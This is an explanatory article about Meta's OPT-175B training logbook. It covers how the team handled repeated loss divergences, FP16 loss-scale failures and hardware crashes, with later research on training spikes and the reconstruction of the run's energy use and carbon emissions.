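# The OPT-175B training logbook and its record of training instability

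## What is the OPT-175B logbook, and what was the training run meant to achieve?

The OPT-175B logbook is a 114-page diary that engineers at Meta AI, the research division of Facebook's parent company, kept while training a large language model in late 2021 and early 2022. The model, OPT-175B, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OPT stands for Open Pre-trained Transformer, and a transformer is the type of neural network that nearly all large language models use. Meta published the logbook in May 2022 along with the model, the code and a paper.

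In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to "roughly match" the size and performance of GPT-3, and to give the result to other researchers so they could study how such a model works and where it goes wrong. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could attempt a new task from a written instruction or a few examples. Outsiders could send it text through a paid interface but could not access its parameters. The OPT models came fairly close to GPT-3's performance. On sixteen standard language tasks, tested without worked examples, they were about level with GPT-3 on ten and behind on three.

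### The document

The logbook is in the "chronicles" folder of metaseq, the public repository for the team's training code. The repository's front page links to the folder as background reading. The folder also contains a "final update", written after the run ended, and a second logbook for the baselines, which were smaller models that the team trained on the same data with similar settings. Meta AI announced the release on 3 May 2022 in a post titled *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, where it promised "all our notes documenting the development process". The day-to-day logbook was the largest part of those notes.

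The logbook is a single document with the newest entries at the top. In a Hacker News thread where nharada had praised it, another reader observed that Meta used no special software for laboratory notes. A third reader quoted an entry in which the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while replenishing the spare machines. The engineers numbered their attempts and added a decimal for each relaunch, so run 11.3 was run 11 restarted after a memory error. Run 12 produced the finished model.

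Sources differ on how many people worked on OPT-175B. According to the forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, nine people worked around the clock for months, while the paper has nineteen authors. Susan Zhang, a research engineer at Meta and the paper's first author, told a Stanford audience that the core team was five people, though many others had helped along the way. She explained that the team could train only one big model at a time and each attempt took weeks, so a larger group would have had little to do. The five had no operations staff to look after the machines, only the cloud provider's support desk. The people who chose the model's settings also had to deal with hardware problems, and the logbook has many entries on both jobs.

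### Zhang's talks

The entries leave out much that only insiders knew, and Zhang explained a lot of it in talks over the following year. The first was in September 2022 at AI @Scale, an engineering conference. @Scale described the talk as covering the model's whole development, including the limits of what engineers can learn about large experiments from small ones, hardware failures that compound at scale, and numerical problems that begin midway through training.

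On 2 December 2022, Zhang spoke in New Orleans at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers complained in the workshop's description, NeurIPS's *Has it Trained Yet?*, that neural networks still need an inconvenient amount of "babysitting" before they train properly, and Zhang's talk illustrated this at length. Teague (2022), an attendee, called the talk "a treat" and recorded its sequence of attempts, reversals and repairs in unofficial minutes titled *Has It Trained Yet?*

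A run-by-run account, "Trials of developing OPT-175B", followed on 1 March 2023 at the Stanford MLSys Seminar, a series on machine-learning systems. According to the abstract, which Fu (2023) circulated to the seminar's mailing list in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, the experiments would "appear rather haphazard" because the team had too little machine time for full ablations (controlled comparisons that change one choice at a time to measure its effect). Where the engineers changed several settings at once and the run recovered, readers cannot tell from the log which change caused the recovery.

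### Training a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training means feeding the model real text and adjusting its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

The loss measures the model's error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain of the correct token. Engineers watch the average loss over many tokens, which should fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

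To push the loss down, the software computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version the rule is:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. A rate that is too low slows training, while one that is too high makes the updates overshoot, and the loss may climb and not come back down. The OPT team used AdamW, a refinement of this rule that sizes each parameter's update using two running averages, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Each update uses one batch of text and is called a step.

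Meta trained the model on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. It used Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, eight to a server (also called a node or host). The model was far too big for a single GPU. At two bytes each, 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes, and AdamW's two running averages per parameter, at four bytes each, take up another 1.4 terabytes. The team therefore divided the work in two ways at once. Tensor parallelism cuts the large matrices in each layer into slices, so that a group of GPUs (eight in this case) computes the layer together. Fully sharded data parallelism gives each group its own portion of the batch and spreads the stored parameters and averages across the cluster.

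In this arrangement, every GPU holds something the others need at every step, so a fault in one halts the whole job. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and of AdamW's averages. A restart means stopping the job, if it is still running, and resuming from a checkpoint, either by hand or automatically. The cluster then has to repeat the work done since that checkpoint. Engineers can also restart on purpose, from an older checkpoint and with different settings, when the hardware is fine but the loss is rising.

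### The assignment

The team formed around September 2021. Teague recorded that five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. The minutes give the planned amount of training data as "300M" tokens, a slip for 300 billion, the length of the schedule in the paper. Early calculations showed that the training itself would need about 33 days of continuous running.

That estimate can be checked using the total computation, which the final update gives as 4.30 × 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Zhang and colleagues report a speed of up to 147 trillion such operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, 1,024 GPUs would finish in 33 days and 992 GPUs in 34, assuming no crashes, restarts or slowdowns.

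Training for 33 of the three months' days left a comfortable margin of about two months for design and tuning, but about ten false starts used up October, and run 12 began only in mid-November. Even if nothing else had gone wrong, it would have ended in the third week of December, and the team also wanted time to benchmark the model before the end of the year. The team's goals were correspondingly modest. Asked about them at Stanford, Zhang said that at the time they had simply wanted a low enough loss and good benchmark scores, and that comparisons with rival models could come later.

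Zhang's Stanford talk put the cluster at 1,024 GPUs, while the paper gives 992. The difference is 32 GPUs, or four nodes of eight, which were left out of the job. Teague noted that during run 11 the team saw the need to hold a few GPUs back to replace others that failed at random, and the entry about the deleted cluster mentions such "buffer nodes". It was worth keeping three per cent of the machines idle because one dead GPU could stop the other 991, and a team without spares would have had to wait for the cloud provider to find a replacement each time.

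### The model and its data

Zhang and colleagues mostly followed GPT-3's architecture and settings, for transparency and to reduce the risk of instability. This was a sensible policy for a team that had the resources for only one full attempt. OPT-175B has 96 layers and represents each token internally as a list of 12,288 numbers. Those two figures nearly determine the model's size. A standard transformer layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters, with 4*d*² in the part that relates tokens to one another and 8*d*² in the part that processes each token separately. Ninety-six layers of width 12,288 come to 174 billion parameters, and the tables that turn tokens into numbers supply most of the rest.

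Each batch held about 2 million tokens, in passages of 2,048. At exactly 2 million tokens per batch, training on 300 billion tokens would take 150,000 steps, but Zhang gives about 143,000. "2M" here probably means the nearest power of two, 2,097,152, which is 1,024 passages of 2,048. At the planned pace, each step would take about twenty seconds.

The text came from three places, and almost all of it is in English:

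- **Corpora from RoBERTa**, an earlier Meta language model: books, stories, and an updated set of news articles that runs to 28 September 2021.
- **Parts of the Pile**, a public collection of text for training language models. The team kept, among others, its web pages, Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, US patents, film subtitles and mathematics problems.
- **Reddit discussions**, from which the team took only the longest chain of replies in each thread. This cut the Reddit data by about two thirds.

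Zhang and colleagues chose which parts of the Pile to use partly for stability. They left out some parts that tended to cause sudden jumps in the size of the gradient in trials with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They also removed near-duplicate documents, which were especially common in the Pile.

About 180 billion tokens remained, well short of the 300 billion scheduled for training, so the model would go through its data about 1.7 times on average. The team had used all the suitable data the laboratory could find. When someone at Stanford asked what Zhang would change if the project could start over, Zhang said that getting far more data would come before any adjustment to the settings.

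The team spent most of its time on the training settings. Meta's own language researchers used different settings from those OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft had published, and nobody on the team could be sure which would work at 175 billion parameters. The engineers started in October with the in-house values. By run 12 they had moved as close as they could to the settings used in GPT-3 and in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's openly available training code.

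The team kept one notable departure from GPT-3's settings, a peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice GPT-3's 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. The plan was to raise the rate from zero to that peak over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it gradually to a tenth of the peak by the end of the 300 billion tokens.

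## Why did the loss diverge, and what did the team change during the run?

The loss diverged repeatedly while OPT-175B was training, and nobody has established why. The one good clue was that values in the model's final layer tended to rise sharply around the time that calculations began to exceed the range of FP16, the 16-bit number format the engineers were using. When the loss diverged, they usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. This worked well enough to finish the model, but they changed so many other things during the run that it is a poor test of any single remedy.

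### From ten false starts to run 12

During the ten or so false starts of October 2021, the engineers reduced the weight decay (a slight pull on every parameter towards zero), adjusted the gradient clipping and moved towards GPT-3's settings. Teague noted that they often then went back to the previous configuration. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team realised only later that some of these runs had been wasted because of a bug in the tensor-parallel code, which splits each layer across eight GPUs. Small trials were more useful, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter runs that exposed the troublesome parts of the Pile.

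Run 11, in early November, was the first attempt at the full training run, using the team's best guesses. It soon needed restarts. The engineers lowered the clipping threshold and made two changes to the model itself:

- **GELU to ReLU.** These are two versions of the simple function that a transformer applies to values inside each layer. ReLU turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones alone, while GELU follows a smooth curve close to that. One common formula for GELU contains the cube of the input, and in FP16 the cube of anything much above 40 is too large to store. ReLU avoids that risk, though Teague recorded no reason for the switch.
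- **Learned positional embeddings.** A transformer needs to be told the order of its tokens, so it adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its position. The team replaced a fixed pattern of sine waves with numbers that the model learns during training.

After watching run 11's curves, the engineers abandoned it and began run 12, which was also unstable. Instability often followed a drop in a number called the loss scale, which had already fallen to zero during run 11.

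### Why a falling loss scale is a warning

Zhang and colleagues kept the model's parameters in FP16 and AdamW's running averages in a 32-bit format. FP16 saves memory and time, but its nonzero magnitudes only range from about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 65,504. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ therefore rounds to zero and contributes nothing to its parameter's update.

Loss scaling avoids this problem. Before computing the gradients, the software multiplies the loss by a factor such as 1,024. Every gradient grows by the same factor, so 10⁻⁸ becomes roughly 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can hold. The software then divides the gradients by 1,024 in 32-bit format before updating the parameters.

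Scaling also enlarges gradients that are already large. A gradient of 100 becomes 102,400, which exceeds the limit and becomes infinity in FP16. When the software finds an infinity, it skips the whole step and lowers the scale, typically by half. At a scale of 512, the same gradient becomes 51,200, which fits. After a set number of steps without an overflow, the software raises the scale again. In a healthy run, the scale hovers just below the point where the largest gradients overflow, and an occasional skipped step is harmless.

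A loss scale that keeps falling points to a more serious problem. Falling from 1,024 to below 1 takes eleven more halvings than doublings, and by then some value in the calculation is exceeding the 16-bit limit of 65,504 even without magnification. A scale below 1 also shrinks the gradients, and at 1/1,024 every gradient smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁵ becomes zero. If the overflow happens earlier, while the model is still computing the loss, lowering the scale cannot help, and the software keeps skipping steps as the scale approaches zero.

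Zhang and colleagues noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the loss scale crashed to zero and the activation norm of the final layer (the square root of the sum of its squared outputs) spiked. Oversized activations could have caused the overflows that lowered the loss scale. But overly large updates could also have caused all three events, so the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

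The team chose restart points where the loss scale was at least 1.0 and after which the activation norms trended downwards instead of growing without limit. The newest checkpoint was often unsuitable because the instability might already have begun by then.

A later run supports the idea that the restart point itself matters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of a 375-billion-parameter model whose loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run resumed ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within a few steps. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later.

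### The changes and their reported effects

**Lowering the learning rate** was the team's main remedy. Elementary theory explains why this can work. In plain gradient descent, each step multiplies a parameter's distance from the bottom of a valley by 1 − *ηλ*, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* measures how sharply the valley curves. If *λ* is 10 and *η* is 0.25, the factor is −1.5, so each step moves the parameter across the valley to a higher point on the other side. If *η* is 0.15, the factor is −0.5 and the parameter settles. Training becomes unstable once *ηλ* passes 2, so a lower learning rate keeps it stable at sharper curvatures, whatever caused them.

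The high peak learning rate is an obvious possible cause of the divergence, but it cannot be the only one. The planned peak of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ was double GPT-3's. It was also higher than the 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ used for the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, although larger models in the OPT family otherwise had equal or lower rates. But the 66B model also needed several restarts, and Teague's notes on Zhang's talk describe it as even more unstable than the 175B model.

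*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that a much lower learning rate prevented spikes in a family of chemistry models, but slowed learning and led to a higher final loss.

Early in training, the team cut the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 and found that this helped. Clipping scales down any gradient whose norm, taken over all parameters together, exceeds the threshold, and keeps its direction the same. A gradient of norm 3 would shrink to 1 under the old threshold and to 0.3 under the new one. A gradient of norm 0.5 would pass unchanged under the old threshold but shrink to 0.3 under the new one.

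AdamW divides each gradient by its own recent typical size, so if clipping shrank every gradient by the same factor, the updates would hardly change. The lower clipping threshold probably helped by stopping a few unusual batches from having an outsized effect.

The engineers also tried replacing AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler rule that doesn't use running averages. According to Teague, they used an approximation of SGD. Progress soon levelled off, and they went back to AdamW.

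Resetting the loss scale rescued some runs but not others, as one would expect if some overflows were temporary and others came from activations that were still growing.

The team switched to a newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's training code, which reduced the pressure on activation norms and made training faster. Zhang and colleagues do not say which part of the update was responsible.

No ablation isolated these effects. The team typically went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate at the same time, so some of OPT's recoveries might have happened without the lower rate. The K2-Horizon run got past a spike by restarting from a checkpoint further back.

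### What Zhang would have done differently

At NeurIPS, Zhang acknowledged that not using bfloat16 had been an oversight. This 16-bit format devotes more bits to range and fewer to precision than FP16 does. It reaches about 3.4 × 10³⁸, like the usual 32-bit format, and can represent a gradient of 10⁻⁸ without loss scaling. Its values are more widely spaced, however, so the next value after 1 is about 1.008, compared with 1.001 in FP16. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) had already recommended the format as a way to avoid the extra tuning that FP16 required, and the team's A100 GPUs supported it.

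The best comparison is BLOOM, a model of almost the same size (176 billion parameters) that an international group trained in 2022. Its developers first ran experiments with 104 billion parameters in FP16 on older GPUs, and these diverged beyond recovery. They trained the final model in bfloat16, and *BLOOM* (2022) reports that this solved the problem. But they had also added a normalisation step after the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers, so bfloat16 may not be the only reason for the improvement.

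Large models could also be trained in FP16, as *GLM-130B* (2022) shows for a model with 130 billion parameters. Its developers found abnormally large gradients in the embedding layer, shrank them, and had only three divergences in the final run, all late. K2-Horizon's developers used bfloat16 for the main calculations and still had to return to a checkpoint before the latest one 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. Bfloat16 would very likely have ended OPT-175B's overflows, but whatever made the activations grow might have remained.

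Using bfloat16 would also have removed a useful warning sign, since a bfloat16 run normally has no loss scale to monitor. K2-Horizon's developers tested whether the gradient norm could predict spikes instead, but found a signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when it may already have begun.

Zhang also regretted that the hardest problems were difficult to reproduce in smaller models, so the team could not study them cheaply. Later work at Meta found the same. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reported no explosive divergence in models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, moderate instability at 65 billion and prominent spikes at 546 billion. Trials at 1.3 billion parameters could help the OPT team screen its data, but a smooth trial at that size did not show that the full model would be stable. The team was also surprised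 that the best settings on A100s differed from those on the older V100s.

### Google's alternative: skip the data

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model announced in April 2022, had similar trouble. *COPUS* (2026) puts the number of loss spikes at roughly 20. After a spike, Google's engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not come back.

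They then trained the model on the skipped batches at another point in the run, and the loss did not spike. As Molybog and colleagues point out, the text alone therefore did not cause the spikes. A spike occurred only when the model trained on a particular batch while in a particular state. By that logic, the OPT team's removal of troublesome Pile subsets could make spikes less likely but could not rule them out.

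PaLM's method repeats some steps and skips a little data, but leaves the learning rate unchanged. OPT's method lowers the learning rate, which slows learning from then on. The developers of GLM-130B wrote that the OPT team had also skipped data by hand, but Zhang and colleagues do not list this among their changes.

Molybog and colleagues found that skipping batches works well only earlier in training, because spikes become more frequent later. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used high learning rates to cause sudden spikes in small models, and skipping the batches that triggered them only delayed the next spike. Other developers have automated skipping. For the 300-billion-parameter model described in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the software discards an update when it detects a spike and mixes the same text back into later batches.

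### Later explanations

The 2023 theory paper was partly the OPT team's own second look at the problem. Zhang is its last-listed author, and four more of its authors had worked on OPT. It puts the blame on Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. Leaving out weight decay, Adam's rule is:

change in parameter = −*η* × *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

Here *m* is the running average of the gradient, *v* is the running average of its square, and *ε* is a constant, 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

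Molybog and colleagues argue that the instability starts when gradients in the model's early layers become smaller than *ε*. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ moves its parameter by only 0.09 of the learning rate, compared with 0.91 for a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, so these layers almost stop changing. Because they barely change and the batches are large, their gradients are nearly the same at every step. Meanwhile the rest of the model keeps changing, until an unusual batch produces a large gradient in the early layers. Almost every parameter in the layer then moves by nearly the full learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small, and the combined movement has little to do with the direction that lowers the loss. The loss rises and the gradients grow, so the next update increases the loss further.

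Some evidence fits the theory. In the 546-billion-parameter run, gradients in the early layers jumped one step before the loss did, and the two smaller models that never spiked lacked the pattern of updates that the theory links to instability. The theory also explains why lowering the learning rate and skipping batches both help. The 65-billion-parameter model had the same width and batch size as the stable 30-billion one but more than twice as many layers, which suggests that depth is a factor. But the 546-billion-parameter model differed from all the others in depth, width and batch size at once, and none of the data came from OPT-175B. The theory also doesn't explain why the loss sometimes fails to come back down, which was the problem the OPT team faced. Molybog and colleagues wrote that confirming Adam's role would require a comparison with SGD. The OPT engineers had tried SGD, but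 it stalled too quickly to settle the question.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, found a different fault in the same optimizer. When training goes well, gradients shrink and *v* shrinks with them, which increases the effective step, *η*/√*v*. On a simple parabola with a curvature of 1, the loss always spiked when *η*/√*v* reached about 38. This matches the theoretical limit, 2(1 + *β*₁)/(1 − *β*₁), where *β*₁ = 0.9 sets how long past gradients affect *m*. The spike grows large because *v* is slow to increase when gradients rise again. Averaging *v* over fewer steps helps, but OPT-175B already did this. Its setting of 0.95 averages over roughly 20 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the common default of 0.999.

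Chen and colleagues studied the output end of the network, close to where the OPT team saw its warning signs. In their small models, the raw scores for each possible next token slowly grew, rounding errors grew with them, and the loss eventually diverged permanently. Lower precision in the output layer made the loss diverge sooner, and 32-bit precision prevented divergence for as long as they trained. The same process may have affected OPT-175B, but the small models had seen about 570 tokens per parameter, while OPT-175B's schedule allowed for fewer than two.

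More than one of these explanations could be correct. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the cause of spikes in large training runs as an open problem.

The clearest documented repair comes from Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen. In 2025 the loss of its 32-billion-parameter model began to spike, and the engineers tried many of the OPT team's fixes. They cut the gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2, limited the size of updates, skipped bad steps, rebuilt the optimizer's averages and switched to another optimizer. The spikes kept returning, and by step 80,000 they were unavoidable.

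The engineers then added QK norm. A transformer compares each token's "query" with other tokens' "keys" to determine how much attention to give each one. QK norm rescales both first, so the scores cannot grow without limit. The engineers resumed training from the parameters at step 80,000 and gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss was worse at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens (6.5 billion according to Marin's separate write-up of the repair), and the spikes disappeared.

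This is better evidence than anything from the OPT run, because several other remedies had already failed on the same model, but it is not a clean ablation, because the learning rate changed too. It also suggests that OPT's remedies may have treated symptoms rather than the cause, because clipping and restarts kept Marin's model going for a while, but only a change to the architecture ended the instability. It is hard to say whether the same change would have steadied OPT-175B, since Zhang and colleagues reported on the outputs of the final layer, not the attention scores that QK norm controls.

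## How much time, energy and carbon did the run take, and what did hardware failures add?

Training OPT-175B took 56 days by Zhang's count, although the computation behind the finished model would have taken only about 34. Hardware failures and diverging loss explain most of the other 22 days, but nobody has published how much time each took. Meta estimated the run's emissions at 75 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, excluding the lost time.

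### Counting the failures

Zhang and colleagues reported that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 hosts over two months. They inferred 70 or more automatic restarts from the difference between these two figures, reasoning that the remaining hosts were replaced after crashes that the software handled alone.

The inference assumes one replaced host per restart, which was not always true. One logbook entry, quoted in *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, reads "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI", apparently two machines at once. If the engineers often did this, there were fewer than 70 automatic restarts. But a job can also crash and restart without anyone replacing a machine, for instance after a brief network fault, and such crashes would raise the number.

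If the estimate is right, hardware interrupted the run about 105 times, or once every 13 hours on average. The team replaced the equivalent of four fifths of the 124 nodes the job used at a time.

A large cluster breaks down more often than a small one because it has more parts, so the fairer comparison is per GPU-hour (one GPU running for one hour). OPT-175B had about one hardware restart per 12,700 GPU-hours. BLOOM, which trained on 384 GPUs of the same type, had one or two GPU failures a week, or one per 32,000 to 65,000 GPU-hours. Part of the gap arises because the OPT figure covers every kind of hardware fault and BLOOM's covers only GPU failures. Still, *BLOOM* reports that the BLOOM run needed less human intervention than OPT's. Spare nodes took over automatically and the software saved a checkpoint every three hours, so the failures caused little delay. The worst delays, of five to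 ten hours, came from a software bug and full disks.

### Repairing the cluster

When the automatic restart could not deal with a fault, the OPT engineers followed roughly the same steps each time:

1. They paused the run.
2. They ran diagnostic tests on the nodes to find the faulty one.
3. They took the suspect node out of service. Slurm, the program that assigned jobs to machines, has a "drain" setting for this, which stops it from giving the node any more work.
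4. They put a spare node in its place.
5. They put the job back in Slurm's queue, and it resumed from the last checkpoint.

The logbook entries on this work are terse. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quotes "We need to swap out 68." and "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", where 12.52a is the run number. A Hacker News reader who quoted the entry about the deleted cluster called the logbook "DevOps: Nightmare Edition" (DevOps is the job of keeping software systems running).

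According to another entry, leaving nodes idle costs $2,500 an hour. That must be the price of the whole cluster, because for a single node it would mean more than $300 per GPU-hour. Across 1,024 GPUs, it comes to $2.44 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the 22 lost days cost about $1.3 million.

### Where the time went

The run would have taken 34 days if 992 GPUs had worked without a break at 147 trillion operations per second each. By Zhang's count of 56 days, 61 per cent of the time was productive. The project's files give a longer period of 63 calendar days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which lowers the share to 54 per cent. The extra week may be run 11, which the team abandoned, because 56 days before 6 January was 11 November, shortly before run 12 began.

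Both percentages slightly understate how much of the time the machines were training, because they are based on the team's top speed of 147 trillion operations per second. On slower days, the same amount of training took longer.

The rest of the time went on hardware failures and loss divergences. Hardware failures would account for all 22 days only if each of the 105 hardware restarts had taken five hours. Some manual restarts may well have taken that long, but an automatic one should be much quicker. With a checkpoint every three hours, as in BLOOM's run, a crash loses an hour and a half of training on average. Over 105 restarts that adds up to about a week, before any time for diagnosis or for waiting on a replacement. Hardware failures therefore probably added at least several days, and possibly much more, but we can't make a narrower estimate from the totals alone.

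The weeks before run 12 were even less productive. The Hacker News commenter axg11 concluded from the logbook that the team could not fully use its machines until more than half of the project's time had passed.

Meta later automated most of the repair work. In 2024 it trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 of Nvidia's newer H100 GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, that job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and only three needed significant manual work. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of its time training. A talk on large training runs, under the heading "At Scale, Failure is the Default", listed these numbers with OPT's 35 manual restarts (sam.onl, 2026).

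Llama 3's hardware was also more reliable. It had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, about a quarter of OPT's rate. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses nearly the same figure, one H100 failure per 50,000 hours. At OPT's rate, a cluster the size of Llama 3's would have stopped every 46 minutes, or about thirty times a day. That is too often for engineers to repair it by hand, as they could with OPT's cluster, which stopped twice a day.

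Part of the remedy is to find bad machines before they crash a job. Meta's research clusters now run health checks on every node every five minutes and pass the results to the job scheduler, Slurm, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. Such checks are easier for a company that runs its own data centres than they were for the OPT team, which rented its machines. By 2026 automatic restarts had also become standard advice. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a guide for supercomputer users new to training language models, lists them among its lessons.

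### Where the 75 tons comes from

The main text of the OPT paper gives the 75 tons without the calculation behind it, but a simple reconstruction arrives at the same number:

992 GPUs × 34 days × 24 hours = 809,472 GPU-hours

809,472 GPU-hours × 0.4 kilowatts = 324 megawatt-hours (MWh)

324 MWh × 0.231 tons per MWh = 75 tons

The 0.4 kilowatts is the maximum power Nvidia specifies for this GPU. The last factor is carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide equivalent emitted per unit of electricity used. *BLOOM* gives it as 231 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 0.231 tons per MWh.

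This calculation leaves out cooling and losses in power distribution. Data centres express that overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), their total energy divided by the energy their computers use. A PUE of 1.1 would raise the result to 82 tons. The calculation matches Meta's number without the overhead, so Meta probably left it out too.

That inference may be circular. Dividing 75 tons by 324 MWh gives 0.231 tons per MWh, so BLOOM's developers may have calculated the carbon intensity from Meta's total. They marked some figures in their comparison as inferred. If the carbon intensity was one of them, the match is not evidence about overhead.

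Other evidence conflicts on whether Meta's 75 tons for OPT includes overhead. Zhang and colleagues give GPT-3's emissions as 500 tons, citing an estimate of 552 tons with overhead and 502 without. This suggests that they excluded overhead from GPT-3's figure and would have done the same for their own. But *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which OPT emitted 70 tons before overhead and 76.3 after, at a PUE of 1.09. Whoever made that comparison seems to have read Meta's 75 tons as including overhead. The question remains open, but the answer would change the total by only about a tenth.

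The choice of electricity grid affects emissions far more. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on a later family of Meta models, compared several models as if they had all trained in one data centre on average US electricity. This assumption raised the estimate for OPT to 137 tons. The estimate for BLOOM rose from 27 tons to 183, because it had trained in France, mostly on nuclear power.

| Estimate for OPT-175B | Energy (MWh) | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | PUE | Emissions (tons) |
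|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | not given | not given | not given | 75 |
| *BLOOM* | 324 | 0.231 | not given | 70 |
| *The environmental impact of ICT* | 324 | 0.231 | 1.09 | 76.3 |
| *LLaMA*, OPT's own grid | 356 | 0.231 | 1.1 | 82 |
| *LLaMA*, average US grid | 356 | 0.385 | 1.1 | 137 |

These estimates are not independent of one another. The energy figures all match 34 days of running at full power without failures, and *LLaMA* cites the OPT team's logs for that duration. None of the figures includes the 22 lost days.

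### One seventh of GPT-3's footprint?

Zhang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that, compared with GPT-3, OPT-175B required "only 1/7th the carbon footprint to develop." The GPT-3 figure comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which estimated that training the model used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tons. The same paper put a passenger jet's round trip between San Francisco and New York at 180 tons.

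The arithmetic holds. GPT-3's emissions were 6.7 times OPT's without overhead, or 7.4 times if only GPT-3's figure includes it. Two separate differences produce this gap:

- **Energy.** Without overhead, GPT-3 used 1,170 MWh, about 3.6 times as much as OPT's 324.
- **Carbon intensity.** GPT-3's electricity emitted 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, about 1.9 times OPT's 0.231.

The evidence for the second difference is weak. Patterson and colleagues used the US average for GPT-3 rather than a figure for the data centre where it trained, and the number for OPT may be a back-calculation. If both models had run on the same grid, OPT's footprint would have been between a quarter and a third of GPT-3's.

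Three differences account for the 3.6-fold energy gap between GPT-3 and OPT. GPT-3 trained on V100s and OPT on the next generation, A100s. Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 trillion operations per second and the A100 at 312 trillion. Allowing for the power each used, the A100 can do about 2.1 times as much work per unit of energy. OPT's training also ran at 47 per cent of its chips' rated speed, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-3, a gain of 2.4 times. But OPT needed 37 per cent more operations than GPT-3, even though the two models have the same number of parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. The likely reason is that the OPT software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. Multiplying the two gains and dividing by 1.37 gives the factor of 3.6.

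So newer chips contributed a factor of about 2.1 and better use of them about 1.8. Software accounts for only part of the second factor, because more memory and faster connections between GPUs also make it easier to keep a chip busy. The power figures aren't quite comparable, because GPT-3's is a measured average that includes the rest of the server, while OPT's is the GPU's specified maximum.

Meta AI gave the software too much credit when it attributed the one-seventh figure to its sharding software combined with Nvidia's tensor parallelism. By the company's own account, its speed was about 17 per cent higher than Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware, which is a respectable gain but a small part of a sevenfold difference. In the paper, Zhang and colleagues also credited the newer GPUs.

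### Emissions beyond the final run

The abstract's claim that OPT-175B had one-seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint "to develop" is misleading, because the 75 tons for OPT-175B and the estimate for GPT-3 both cover only the final training run. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues estimated that OPT-175B's total was roughly twice as high, or about 150 tons, once they included ablations, baselines and downtime.

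Even the doubled estimate may be too low. The eight smaller OPT models have 120 billion parameters in total. If each trained on 300 billion tokens as efficiently as the largest, training them would have emitted about 52 tons. The 22 lost days could add as much as 48 tons, depending on how much power the machines drew while idle. The total could then reach 175 tons, not counting the ablations or October's false starts.

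In its announcement, Meta AI noted that most laboratories do not report the cost of research and development, which can be ten times that of training the final model. Zhang and colleagues hoped the logbook would show the gap between a theoretical estimate that assumes no failures and one that covers a model's whole development. Readers can gauge the downtime by comparing the 34 days with the logbook's dates, but the paper's headline figure is still a theoretical estimate.

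Other developers have since published fuller accounts. BLOOM's final run produced 37 per cent of the emissions from all the project's computing. For that run, *BLOOM* lists 25 tons from the electricity used in training, 11 from manufacturing the equipment and 45 from the idle consumption of the machines and the computing centre. Only the 25 tons from training electricity is comparable with OPT's 75 tons.

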